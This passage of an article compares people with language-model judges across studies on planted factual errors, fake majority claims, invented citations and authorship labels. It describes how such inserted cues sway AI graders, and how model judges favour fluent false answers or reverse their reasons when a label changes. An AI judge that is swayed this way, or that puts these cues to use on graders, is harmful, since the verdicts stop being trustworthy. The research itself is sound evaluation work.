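| Several minor errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Grammatical faults | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct but short | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

Crowd workers barely distinguished several minor errors from several major ones. They probably did look at the answers, but judged the writing without considering whether the content was true. Carelessness doesn't fit their other results. If attentive crowd workers judged like the experts, about 71% of the crowd's verdicts would have to be coin flips or ties to pull the experts' 83% down to the crowd's 59%. That much noise would also have reduced the preference for good grammar to about 52% and the preference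 for the longer answer to about 55%, but the crowd cared about grammar and length roughly as much as the experts did.

The expert figures are much less certain than the others. Each version appeared in about 33 expert comparisons, against 880 for each of the other groups. A win rate from 33 games has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, or about 60 Elo points, though Wu and Aji justify the small sample by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player. The ratings also start at 1000, and with Wu and Aji's step size, 33 games move a rating only about four fifths of the way to where it would settle. The experts' real preferences were therefore probably a bit stronger than the table shows.

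The models detected factual errors more reliably than the crowd workers did, and GPT-4 detected them more reliably than the experts did, though GPT-4 had written most of the errors. The models also marked down bad grammar about as heavily as dangerous nonsense. Crowd workers didn't clearly distinguish between the two either, but they marked both down only mildly, while the experts marked down the nonsense much more than the bad grammar. The models' prompt asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and didn't mention grammar. An ungrammatical answer may be somewhat less helpful, but it's hard to see why it should lose 98% of the time.

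Not every model that grades text is this severe. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added spelling errors to written responses and scored them with a system based on language models. The average score hardly changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong. The results include no human scores for the misspelled responses, so they don't show whether the system was more forgiving than a person would be.

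### When the wrong answer wins

In each comparison above, the correct answer was at least as good as the other answer in every respect. The harder test compares a true answer with a false one that is longer or more fluent. This table gives the chance that the true answer wins.

| True answer | False answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Long, several minor errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |
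| Ungrammatical | Fluent, several minor errors | 48% | 62% | 8% | 17% |
| Ungrammatical | Fluent, several major errors | 49% | 78% | 37% | 39% |

GPT-4 gave the long answer with several minor errors 1206 points and the short correct one 1096. The experts scored them almost equally, at 1024 and 1029, but they made so few comparisons that their true rate of preferring the long answer could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes identified several major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. So part of the problem is how GPT-4 weighed errors it had identified.

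The abstract concludes that raters favor answers with factual errors over answers that are short or ungrammatical. For grammar, this is much truer of the two models than of people. The crowd was close to indifferent, and the experts preferred correct but ungrammatical answers to answers with major factual errors by a margin too large to be noise. Spelling mistakes mattered much less than bad grammar. GPT-4 would choose a correct but misspelled answer over a fluent one with major factual errors about 88% of the time.

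All four groups favored longer answers. Averaging the Elo gap between the long and short versions over the six kinds of answer gives a preference for the long version of about 63% among crowd workers, 71% among experts, 82% for Claude-1 and 86% for GPT-4. Wu and Aji write that experts showed the least length bias, but they counted choices over all the comparisons, including those in which the longer answer was also the wrong one, and experts were better at rejecting wrong answers. Some of the models' preference for length may also come from the prompt, which asked them to consider the level of detail, since a 100-word answer usually contains more detail than a 50-word answer.

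### Agreement and order

Wu and Aji measured agreement on individual comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. For every other pair of groups, it ranged from 0.08 (crowd workers and experts) to 0.14 (experts and Claude-1). If two raters would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.08 means they agreed about 45% of the time, and 0.51 means about 71%.

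Wu and Aji explain the apparent conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 and people agree more than 80% of the time. That figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts, and it falls to about 60% when they are included. People also declared far more ties than the models did, which lowers kappa. The models probably agreed with each other partly because they all penalized bad grammar.

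Wu and Aji give conflicting accounts of how answer order affected crowd workers. In the introduction they describe crowd workers as almost unbiased, but in the results they attribute a "distinct and notable preference" for the first answer to crowd workers and both models. It is therefore unclear from the study whether crowd workers share the models' position bias, though in both passages the models lean toward the first answer and the experts toward the second. The ratings should be mostly unaffected by answer order, because crowd workers and models judged every pair in both orders.

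### Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji suspected that raters giving a single verdict let polish make up for factual errors, so they repeated the experiment with separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. When judging accuracy alone, GPT-4 preferred the short correct answer to the long one with several minor errors about 72% of the time, up from 35% with a single verdict. It preferred the ungrammatical but true answer to the one with major errors 78% of the time, up from 37%.

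The scores still influenced one another. When judging accuracy, GPT-4 preferred the correct answer in good English to the correct answer in bad English 74% of the time. When judging language, it preferred the correct answer to the one with several major factual errors 92% of the time, although both were in fluent English. Some of this influence may be justified, because a garbled sentence can be ambiguous, but it looks more like a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the rating of each quality.

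Crowd workers hardly improved. On accuracy they gave 963 points to the short correct answer and 955 to the short answer with several major errors, so they barely preferred the correct one. The experts distinguished the two extremes on accuracy, but they rated the long answer with several minor errors about the same as the short correct one (1044 against 1040). They may have missed the minor errors, as a reader who can't look up John Zen probably would.

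People gave all three verdicts on one screen, while GPT-4 received a separate request for each. When Wu and Aji put all three questions into one prompt, GPT-4's accuracy ratings got worse, and it again placed a long answer with one minor error above the short correct one. Even so, it preferred the short correct answer to the one with several minor errors 63% of the time, so the format difference explains only part of GPT-4's advantage over the crowd.

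### Were people tested in the Singapore study?

Newer models had replaced both of Wu and Aji's judges by the time their paper appeared in conference proceedings in January 2025. Later that year, a study led from the National University of Singapore seemed to show that model judges are very bad at noticing mistakes. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students, then asked the same models whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 90% of the time.

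Jain and colleagues didn't compare the AI judges with people doing the same job. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, but the researchers used those labels as the correct answers. We therefore don't know how much of the invalid feedback a typical programming teacher would have caught. A tired teacher with 366 programs to check might have done no better than the AI judges.

The researchers also planted no errors, and the invalid feedback consisted of mistakes that the models had made on their own. This may explain much of the contrast with Wu and Aji. A model plants an error deliberately, but when it gives a student bad advice by accident, it would presumably judge that advice plausible, and a similar model might too. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since judging one piece of feedback about code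 is harder than noticing which of two answers recommends 10 cups of coffee. Still, a model's score on errors that another model planted is probably a poor guide to how it handles errors that models make by accident.

### People and models on the same planted errors

The cleanest comparison is an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, described in the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. They put common errors, such as omissions and confusions of left and right, into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, GPT-4 caught 82.7%, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. With 200 reports, chance could account for much of these gaps. GPT-4 needed 3.5 seconds per report and the fastest human reader needed 25.1. GPT-4 performed about as well as trained people who were looking for errors, whereas it outperformed Wu and Aji's crowd workers,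 who were choosing the better answer.

Doctors did somewhat better than models on *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark of clinical notes with medical errors. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), the best doctor scored 0.77 on correcting the errors and the best model scored 0.70. The models included Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, so newer models may have closed the gap.

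Liu and Shah planted one technical error in each of 13 computer science papers, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. Two reviews of AI in peer review, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) and *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, describe this as comparable to human performance. But with 13 papers, the 95% interval for GPT-4's detection rate runs from about 25% to 81%, so GPT-4 could be much better or much worse than people. The second review also mentions that GPT-4, reading 15 short medical articles, missed mismatches between titles and contents but focused on typographical errors. This resembles its severity about grammar in Wu and Aji's experiment.

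The most informative recent study, Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), collected 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, including 140 that GPT-4.1 had written under instructions to insert a factual error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers checked the answers section by section, as did GPT-5. When two people, or a person and GPT-5, disagreed about a section, general practitioners and, separately, professional fact-checkers reviewed it. Measured against those reviewers' decisions, a single human annotator found about 20% of the errors, while GPT-5 found 71% (by the doctors' decisions) or 80% (by the fact-checkers'). About 90% of the sections GPT-5 flagged did contain an error.

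That comparison favors GPT-5. An error counted only if someone had flagged it or the researchers had a particular reason to check the section, and GPT-5 had supplied many of the candidates. The doctors also saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before their final decision. They identified errors in 65% of cases at first and in another 20% after reading the comments, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have raised GPT-5's score. Fresh runs of GPT-5, whose output hadn't helped to build the list of errors, found 67% and 74%, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59% and 65%. The people were also told that checking references wasn't part of the task. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they would have to be severe to close it, since it is more than 40 points. The results also combine planted errors with natural ones, so they can't show whether GPT-5's lead depends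 on errors that another OpenAI model had inserted.

Annotators with medical expertise found fewer errors than the students and AI researchers. Expertise evidently doesn't help much if people skim or overlook errors they consider harmless. Annotators also rated each answer as a whole. When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate". This agrees with Wu and Aji's finding about crowd workers and suggests that a single overall rating is a bad way to find errors, even when the rater knows the subject.

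### Benchmarks without human readers

Several experiments from 2026 plant errors but have only models look for them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers. The systems he tested each caught between 30 and 71, and together they caught 93. He had made the other seven by deleting information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system found more than 80% of the planted "general issues", one type of error, in astrophysics and machine learning papers, while two open-weights reviewers found less than 3% of all the planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in manuscripts that had human review scores, but used those scores only to check whether the models' scores rose and fell with them.

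These detection rates are hard to interpret without human readers for comparison. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, had radiologists write four kinds of error into 256 radiology reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors overall, but only between a third and a half of the physiologically impossible findings, such as metal calcifications in the brain. The researchers write that trained radiologists would rapidly identify such statements, which sounds plausible, but they didn't test any radiologists, and the experiment by Gertz and colleagues suggests that radiologists miss 10 to 20% of more ordinary errors. All 1,024 reports that the models checked contained an error, so a model that flagged every report would have scored 100%. Litvak didn't measure false alarms either.

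Model-written errors may also be too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers and warns that unnatural wording could give them away. People who rated 50 of the altered passages gave them relatively low scores for how well the text flowed. A model judge could do well on such a test by noticing clumsy wording that a person reading for content might miss.

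People and models often find different errors, even when they find about equally many. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, both marked natural errors in the same texts, and only 24% of the text that models had correctly marked overlapped with what people had marked. The researchers judged 45.3% of a sample of 108 human annotations correct, about the same share as for the models. Cecil and Freedman also found that GPT-5 caught far more errors than any one annotator but missed some that the annotators had found.

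## Fake citations, majority claims and irrelevant remarks

In 2023, Koo and colleagues ran an experiment called CoBBLEr, in which both crowd workers and language models compared answers that came with added notes, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer or a remark that the answer's author likes oranges. The claim is a much weaker reason to choose an answer than a factual error is to mark one down, because raters can read both answers and decide for themselves, and the remark is no reason at all. Most of the models tested are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows how much a comparison between humans and models can depend on the scoring rule and on which model is chosen to represent models in general.

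### What the crowd workers saw

The researchers picked 25 of their 50 questions for the human part. One was whether Queen Elizabeth I read Jean-Paul Sartre's works. Workers saw a reference answer (no, because the queen died three centuries before Sartre's birth) and two model answers labeled System A and System B. Below the answers, the researchers added a claim that 85% of people believed one of them was better. In the test of irrelevant remarks, they instead added a claim that one system liked apples and oranges, played a lot of soccer and basketball, had been around Europe twice or could do a 60-second handstand.

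The reference answer probably made people harder to sway, because anyone who has just read the dates can check an answer against them and has little need for the opinion of the 85%. The models got the same reference answer, so it doesn't obviously favor people or models. But the note about the 85% might have a larger effect on a public leaderboard, where raters get no reference answer.

Each worker made thirty comparisons (15 pairs, each shown twice), all about the same question. Three workers judged every comparison, which gave 2,250 verdicts per cue on 375 distinct pairs. The workers had each completed more than 10,000 tasks with an approval rate above 97% and had passed a qualification round of three examples, though reading thirty comparisons about one question may have tired them.

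Koo and colleagues compared these workers only with Vicuna, a small open model with 13 billion parameters. The table adds their results for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which judged all 5,250 pairs, and the score a rater would get by flipping a coin.

| | Majority claim | Irrelevant remark | Position | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd workers | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
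| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Coin flips | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The position score is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the same position in both orders, counting only the position the rater favored more. The workers scored slightly below the level expected from random choice, and Vicuna scored slightly above it.

The length scores for people and Vicuna are nearly the same, but the human score of 0.52 carries very little information. Koo and colleagues computed the share of choices that went to longer answers and the share that went to shorter ones, and reported the larger, so the score can't be below 0.5 and doesn't show which length people preferred. Wu and Aji's crowd workers chose the longer version about 63% of the time, but GPT-4 had written one answer to be twice as long as the other. The CoBBLEr pairs came from different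 models, and Koo and colleagues capped every answer at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so the differences in length were probably smaller.

### Did the majority claim sway people?

How large a bias 0.47 represents depends on how the researchers counted biased pairs. According to the appendix, they divided each worker's number of biased pairs by 15, the number of distinct pairs the worker saw. This suggests that a pair counted as biased only if the worker sided with the 85% claim both times. A worker choosing at random would then score 0.25 on average, so 0.47 would be a sizable bias.

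The main text defines the bias more loosely, counting a rater as influenced if it chooses the answer that the claim favors. This could mean that every comparison counted separately. A rater that ignores the claim would then choose the favored answer exactly half of the time, since the claim favors each answer once. A value of 0.47 would therefore indicate no bias, or a very slight tendency to distrust the majority.

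Two other numbers in the table make the both-times rule much more likely. If the researchers had counted every comparison separately in the position test, the shares for the first and second positions would have added up to 1, so the larger could not have been 0.20. For the irrelevant remark, separate counting would mean that workers avoided the system that likes oranges in 65% of comparisons, which is hard to believe. Koo and colleagues don't state the rule for the human experiment, but 25% is probably the right baseline.

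Even so, 47% is not the share of pairs in which the claim swayed people, because noise raises the score too. Suppose a worker follows the claim in a share $f$ of the pairs, flips a coin in a share $q$, and has a steady preference for one answer in the rest. Then

$$\text{score} = f + \frac{q}{4}$$

If there were no coin flips, workers followed the claim in 47% of the pairs. If there were instead no steady preferences, $q = 1 - f$ and $f = (0.47 - 0.25)/0.75$, or 29%. The true figure should lie between these two, unless some workers deliberately went against the claim, which would make the net effect smaller. The same calculation gives 13% to 35% for the irrelevant remark. For Vicuna, it gives 75% to 81% for the majority claim and 71% to 78% for the remark, so Vicuna was more biased than the crowd however noisy the crowd was.

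The position test is consistent with this much noise. For each position, people picked it both times in up to 20% of pairs, and a crowd would reach 20% if 80% of its verdicts were coin flips. But the workers may instead have made few random choices and had a mild position bias. The published numbers don't distinguish the two explanations.

Sampling error matters less for the majority claim than for the remark. In the worst case, all 15 pairs that a worker judged would come out the same way, so the 75 workers would provide only 75 independent judgments and the standard error would be just under 6 points. On the majority claim, the 34-point gap between people and Vicuna and the 22-point gap between people and coin flips are both far larger than that. But on the remark, people scored only 10 points above coin flips, which is less than two standard errors. It is therefore less certain than it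 looks that an irrelevant sentence about oranges moved people at all, though I would still guess that it moved a few.

### Vicuna was an odd choice

Koo and colleagues conclude that most models are more biased than people, but they compared only one model directly with people, and it reacted very strangely to the majority claim. In a follow-up run on a few models, they changed the claim to say that 0% of people believed the system was better, which should make a rater who follows majorities avoid that answer. The scores of two commercial models fell to zero, ChatGPT's from 0.86 and Cohere's from 0.82. Vicuna's only fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

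Vicuna evidently wasn't following the majority. The researchers suspect that it responded to the phrase about people believing a system is better and ignored the number. Its score of 0.78 for remarks about oranges and handstands suggests a simpler explanation, that Vicuna tended to choose whichever system the extra line mentioned. Human raters scored 0.47 with the claim and 0.35 with the remark, which is at least consistent with some of them having taken the claim seriously. They never saw the 0% version, which would have been the best way to test this.

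Choosing a different model would have led to a different conclusion. On the majority claim, 11 of the 16 models scored above the crowd, and of the five that scored below it, only GPT-4 and Falcon gave usable verdicts more than half the time. On the irrelevant remark, nine models scored below the crowd, including ChatGPT (0.06) and Mistral (0.02). ChatGPT was more biased toward majorities than people were but largely avoided whatever distraction they showed, while GPT-4 appears to avoid both biases.

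The word "appears" is needed because the both-times rule gives a score of zero both to a rater who ignores the claim and to one who always goes against it. GPT-4 may have treated the claim as a trick and picked the other answer, and it would have scored just as well. When the researchers varied the claimed majority between 50% and 85%, GPT-4 scored 0.06 and Vicuna 0.96, so majority claims did affect GPT-4, but only slightly.

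### Three graduate students and identical answers

Raters who respond to such notes have a reasonable defense. If 87% of reviewers really found an answer unhelpful, a sensible person might lower its score in case the reviewers noticed a problem that isn't obvious. A model that does the same would be weighing evidence. Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to test this defense by asking people whether the notes should count.

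Their first round of human ratings covered longer answers and answers with a different tone, but not inserted citations. A second round covered majority notes, citation markers, claims about careful revision and notes about the author's identity, all of which leave the original sentences unchanged. For each of these four cues, three graduate students in computer science compared 250 answers with copies that included the cue. They rated factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality from 1 (the altered copy is much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 for no difference.

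All 16 averages fell between 2.96 and 3.04. Every average passed an equivalence test with a preset margin of 0.30 points, which is positive evidence that people rated the copies about the same. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, cut its average score from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10 when a note claimed that most reviewers disliked the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model overreacted, since competent people saw no loss of quality.

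However, the people and the model did very different tasks. One of the questions describes a man who lies on soft moss and looks up at the trees, and asks where he is. The original answer explains that moss and trees are typically found in a forest. The altered copy adds "[citation needed]" to that sentence and ends with a note that no source supports the claims. A student who sees both versions side by side can see exactly what the experimenters added. Three of the four questions put to the student are whether the facts, the reasoning and the main points survived, and they obviously did, because the sentences are otherwise identical.

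Overall quality is the only one of the four ratings that could realistically have changed, and the side-by-side format makes even that unlikely. Someone who has just judged two copies to be the same in every other respect has little reason to call one worse. The model scored a single answer from 1 to 10, with no clean copy for comparison. If the students had also scored single answers, some with the note and some without, they might have marked down the answer that 87% of reviewers supposedly disliked, or they might have ignored the note. We can't tell from these ratings.

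The experiment also lacks a case in which the students' ratings should have changed. In the first round, even the versions that a model had visibly reworded received averages between 2.94 and 3.02. An altered copy with a planted factual error would have shown whether the students marked down a worse answer. Without it, an average of 3 could mean that the notes didn't sway them or that they clicked through 250 nearly identical pairs without paying attention. They agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.66 to 0.74), which makes purely random clicking unlikely.

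Xu and colleagues also wrote a favorable and an unfavorable version of every note but don't state which one the students saw. If the students saw a mixture, their reactions could have canceled out. The reported p-value for the majority notes is compatible with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between pairs. Favorable notes could therefore have raised the rating by half a point and unfavorable ones lowered it by the same amount, while the average stayed near 3 and the equivalence test still passed.

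The distinction between favorable and unfavorable notes matters for the model too. The following table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average scores, against 5.84 without any cue.

| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority note | 5.38 | 4.28 |
| Citations | 5.86 | 5.05 |

The favorable citation cue is the familiar invented source, such as "(Allen, 2011)" after the claim about moss, and it had no effect on average. The drop to 5.05 comes from the "[citation needed]" markers, which point out missing evidence instead of adding fake evidence. People and the model agree on invented citations, since neither reacted to them, though the people's result has the weaknesses described above.

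A favorable majority note lowered the score by almost half a point, whereas ChatGPT followed the 85% majority when it compared two answers. Perhaps a claim about satisfied reviewers looks like attempted manipulation when a model scores a single answer and is told to be very strict. But the strict wording can't fully explain why unfavorable cues generally had much larger effects than favorable ones, because the same pattern appeared when the prompt only asked for a fair judge.

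The unfavorable majority note lowered scores most on easy questions. On CommonsenseQA, the source of the moss question, the average drop was 2.46 points, compared with roughly one point on questions about medical research or common misconceptions. If the model had used other people's opinions to fill gaps in its own knowledge, scores should have dropped more on the harder questions. This supports the charge of overreaction more strongly than the students' ratings do. Larger models' scores changed less. Averaged over all seven cues, unfavorable versions lowered GPT-4.1's scores by 0.36 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.85.

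### Real citations and researchers' preferences

The students judged invented citations, and they could see that the experimenters had added them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied the citations that language models include in ordinary answers to scientific questions, and which features of those citations are associated with raters' choices. They added nothing to the answers that people judged, so their human results are correlations.

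The data come from two collections. SciArena contains 12,249 pairs of answers that 102 researchers had voted on, and ResearchQA supplied 169 pairs judged by 31 annotators who had doctorates or were in doctoral programs. Four open models, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic, then judged the same pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Skywork-Critic's developers trained it to judge answers. Unlike the models, the human raters could open the cited sources.

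Hou and colleagues separate the number of citations from their variety. They measure variety with the Shannon index,

$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Eight citations to eight different papers give 3, and eight citations spread evenly over four papers give 2. An answer that cites one paper eight times scores 0. A regression then estimates how much more often a rater chooses an answer when its lead over the other answer on some feature grows by one standard deviation, with the other features held fixed. The table shows these changes in percentage points.

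| Feature | People, SciArena | Models, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Models, ResearchQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 | +11.7 | +7.8 (Llama) and +8.8 (Gemma), others unclear |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 (Llama) and −12.8 (Skywork), others unclear | −6.5 | No clear effect |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | Not measured | −10.1 | No clear effect |
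| Longer answer | −1.2, not significant | Strong preference in Gemma and Qwen, almost none in Skywork | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2, none in Skywork |

People preferred answers that drew on more sources but disliked answers crowded with citations. The models also preferred more sources, and on SciArena their preference was about three to four times as strong as people's. People slightly favored older cited papers and the models newer ones, but none of these recency effects was significant.

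Inconsistent citations are the closest thing to fake citations in these data. ResearchQA's answers use numbered markers with a list of references at the end, and sometimes a marker has no entry in the list or an entry has no marker. People chose such answers less often, which is sensible because a missing reference may be one that the model made up. The four AI judges showed no clear penalty for them. The judges had no access to the sources, but they didn't need it to check the markers against the list.

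With only 169 pairs, though, "no clear effect" is weak evidence that the models ignore missing references. Hou and colleagues fitted separate regressions for people and for each model and didn't test whether the human and model effects differ. The human effect of 10 points is large enough to detect, but a model effect of 4 or 5 points might not be. The models could therefore be reacting to missing references as people do, only less strongly.

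The length effects need similar caution. All 169 ResearchQA pairs compare the same two systems, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them usually writes longer answers and people prefer it for some other reason, the regression will attribute part of that preference to length. This could explain why people seem to strongly prefer longer answers on ResearchQA (+21.4) but seem indifferent to length on SciArena, where the answers come from 23 models and the regression controls for how much people like each one. SciArena is therefore the better guide to the effect of length. There, Gemma and Qwen favored longer answers and people did not, which fits the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that raters can reach similar overall verdicts despite having different tastes.

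Hou and colleagues did plant cues in a further experiment, but only for the models. In one answer of each ResearchQA pair, they altered the reference list but not the text. They changed the publication years to future ones or wrong past ones, scrambled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses between entries. Wrong years and scrambled titles made all four judges choose the altered answer less often, by 6 to 20 points. Swapped addresses lowered that rate by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

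So the models do read reference lists, but it is less clear that they check them. With every judge, answers lost 2.7 to 9.2 points more for wrong past years than for future years, even though a paper from the future is the more obvious mistake. The judges may have remembered when some of the papers appeared. They may also have preferred newer references, since random past years make a list look old and future years make it look new. The slight lean toward newer papers on SciArena fits this second explanation, but it was not significant. Giving some papers a wrong year that is more recent than the true one would help separate the two explanations, and giving the same lists to people would show whether researchers notice the wrong years.

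### Majority claims and fake citations in 2026

The models in Hou and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested newer ones with the materials that Ye and colleagues had published (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). Five of the judges were current language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Two more, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were reference points from 2024. The researchers collected no human ratings, so the experiment measures the models' bias but doesn't show whether people would do better.

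It also covered eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge. Most are language models that a developer has retrained to return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. At the median, a judgment from the five current language models cost 37 times as much as one from a decision model, so decision models may well take over much routine judging.

For the majority claim, Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions, each with an answer that its source dataset marks as better and one that it marks as worse. They added a line claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer and counted how often the verdict changed. They then subtracted the changes that occurred when they simply sent the original prompt again:

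$$E = (\text{changed with the cue}) - (\text{changed on a plain repeat})$$

A judge counts as biased only if the whole 95% interval for $E$ lies above 5 changed verdicts in 100. None of the five current language models met that condition for the majority claim, but majority claims may still affect them. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and didn't count as biased only because its interval extended to 5 or lower.

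Two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, Perplexity Decider and Clef, changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts. Something in the conversion from a language model to a decision model, or in the way people query it, brought the bias back. The researchers can't say what, because the two kinds of judge differ in several ways. For instance, the language models wrote a short explanation before giving a verdict, while decision models give no explanation. Five of the eight decision models were biased by the majority claim, and all eight reacted more to a claimed majority of 90% than to one of 60%. An irrelevant remark about one of the answers biased none of them.

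Fake citations are more complicated because a judge can trust or distrust them, and whether either reaction does harm depends on which answer has the citation.

| | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge trusts the citation | More wrong verdicts | Fewer wrong verdicts |
| Judge distrusts the citation | Fewer wrong verdicts | More wrong verdicts |

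Ye and colleagues attached their invented textbook citation only to the worse answer, so a judge that distrusts citations would look robust or even more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues tested invented citations on both the better and the worse answer. The median decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had the fake citation, and 41% when the better answer had it.

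The current language models also reacted to a citation on the better answer, and they were no less sensitive to citations than the 2024 models. It is debatable whether this is a fault. Some of the invented citations were implausible, and a judge that recognizes a made-up book has good reason to trust the answer less, much as people marked down answers with missing references in ResearchQA. But a judge that reacts against any citation, real or not, would penalize answers for citing their sources. Only a test with genuine citations could distinguish these two explanations, and Lukassen and colleagues didn't run one.

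In most tests, the cues mainly changed uncertain verdicts. When a decision model had given its original verdict a probability below 0.6, the cues changed the verdict 30% of the time, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. But fake citations on the better answer overturned even confident verdicts. Majority claims and citations also moved the median decision model's probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its choice. These shifts wouldn't show up in a count of verdicts, but they would matter if developers used the probability as a reward in training.

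The only human figures to compare with these results are from 2023, and the two experiments measured different things. In CoBBLEr, workers probably followed the majority claim in 29% to 47% of the pairs. If they would have chosen the favored answer anyway in half of those, adding the claim to one answer changed about 15 to 24 verdicts in 100. By that rough estimate, the claim changed fewer verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B (6 in 100) than for the crowd, and at least as many for the two decision models built on it (26 and 27). The comparison could easily be off by a factor of two, because the questions and the wording differed, the claim in the 2026 test always supported the worse answer, and the crowd workers were shown a reference answer.

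## Labels that name a human or an AI as the author

Raters have better reason to care who wrote a text than what 85% of people thought of it. Haverals and Martin describe a 1991 experiment in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when the label credited a famous poet than when it credited a computer program. In their own study, released in 2025 and revised in September 2026, they showed labels of this kind to both people and language models. It is the main evidence on whether the two groups respond in the same way.

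### The same texts under three sets of labels

The 556 people and 13 models chose between Queneau's and GPT-4's retellings of the same anecdote in each of thirty styles, with no labels, true labels or reversed labels. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift from true to reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
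| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the models had no preference. True labels lowered the preference for GPT-4's versions by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among the models. Reversed labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau, raised it by 6.2 points among people and 14.7 among the models. Both groups therefore shifted toward the text labeled as human, and the models shifted about two and a half times as much. The two labels always appeared together, so these results can't separate a dislike of AI writing from a liking for human writing.

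### A story without the letter e

One exercise, the lipogram, bans the letter e. Barbara Wright's English translation of Queneau has no e's, while GPT-4's version has nine. A rater who applies the rule should therefore reject GPT-4's version, whichever author the label names.

With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's rule-breaking text. With reversed labels, which attributed that text to a human, only 6 of 33 did, a drop of 20.5 percentage points. The models chose it more often when the labels were reversed, rising 35 points from 11 of 38 verdicts to 23 of 36. GPT-4o Mini even praised the text for leaving out the letter e.

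Haverals and Martin conclude that people stuck to the rule while the models relaxed it for a supposed human author. The conclusion about people rests on very few answers. The 95% interval for the human shift runs from about −42 to +1 points, so the labels may not have changed people's choices at all, and more than a third of those who saw true labels chose the text that broke the only rule. This shift is about three standard errors below the human average of +13.7 points, which suggests that people followed the label less here than elsewhere. But with thirty exercises, chance would produce at least one result that far from the average about one time in twenty. The models also gave fewer independent verdicts than the total suggests, because 13 models judged each pair three times.

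The Cockney exercise produced one of the largest shifts among the models. Wright spelled out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 used slang such as "geezer" and mostly kept the standard spelling. Either approach is defensible, so the judges had no rule to check. The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 verdicts with true labels and in 35 of 39 with reversed labels, a shift of 67 percentage points. People shifted by 11.6 points, less than the standard error for a single exercise.

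### Reasons that change sides

The models also explained their choices. With true labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's phonetic spelling as a sign of commitment to the accent. With reversed labels, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same text "nearly incomprehensible".

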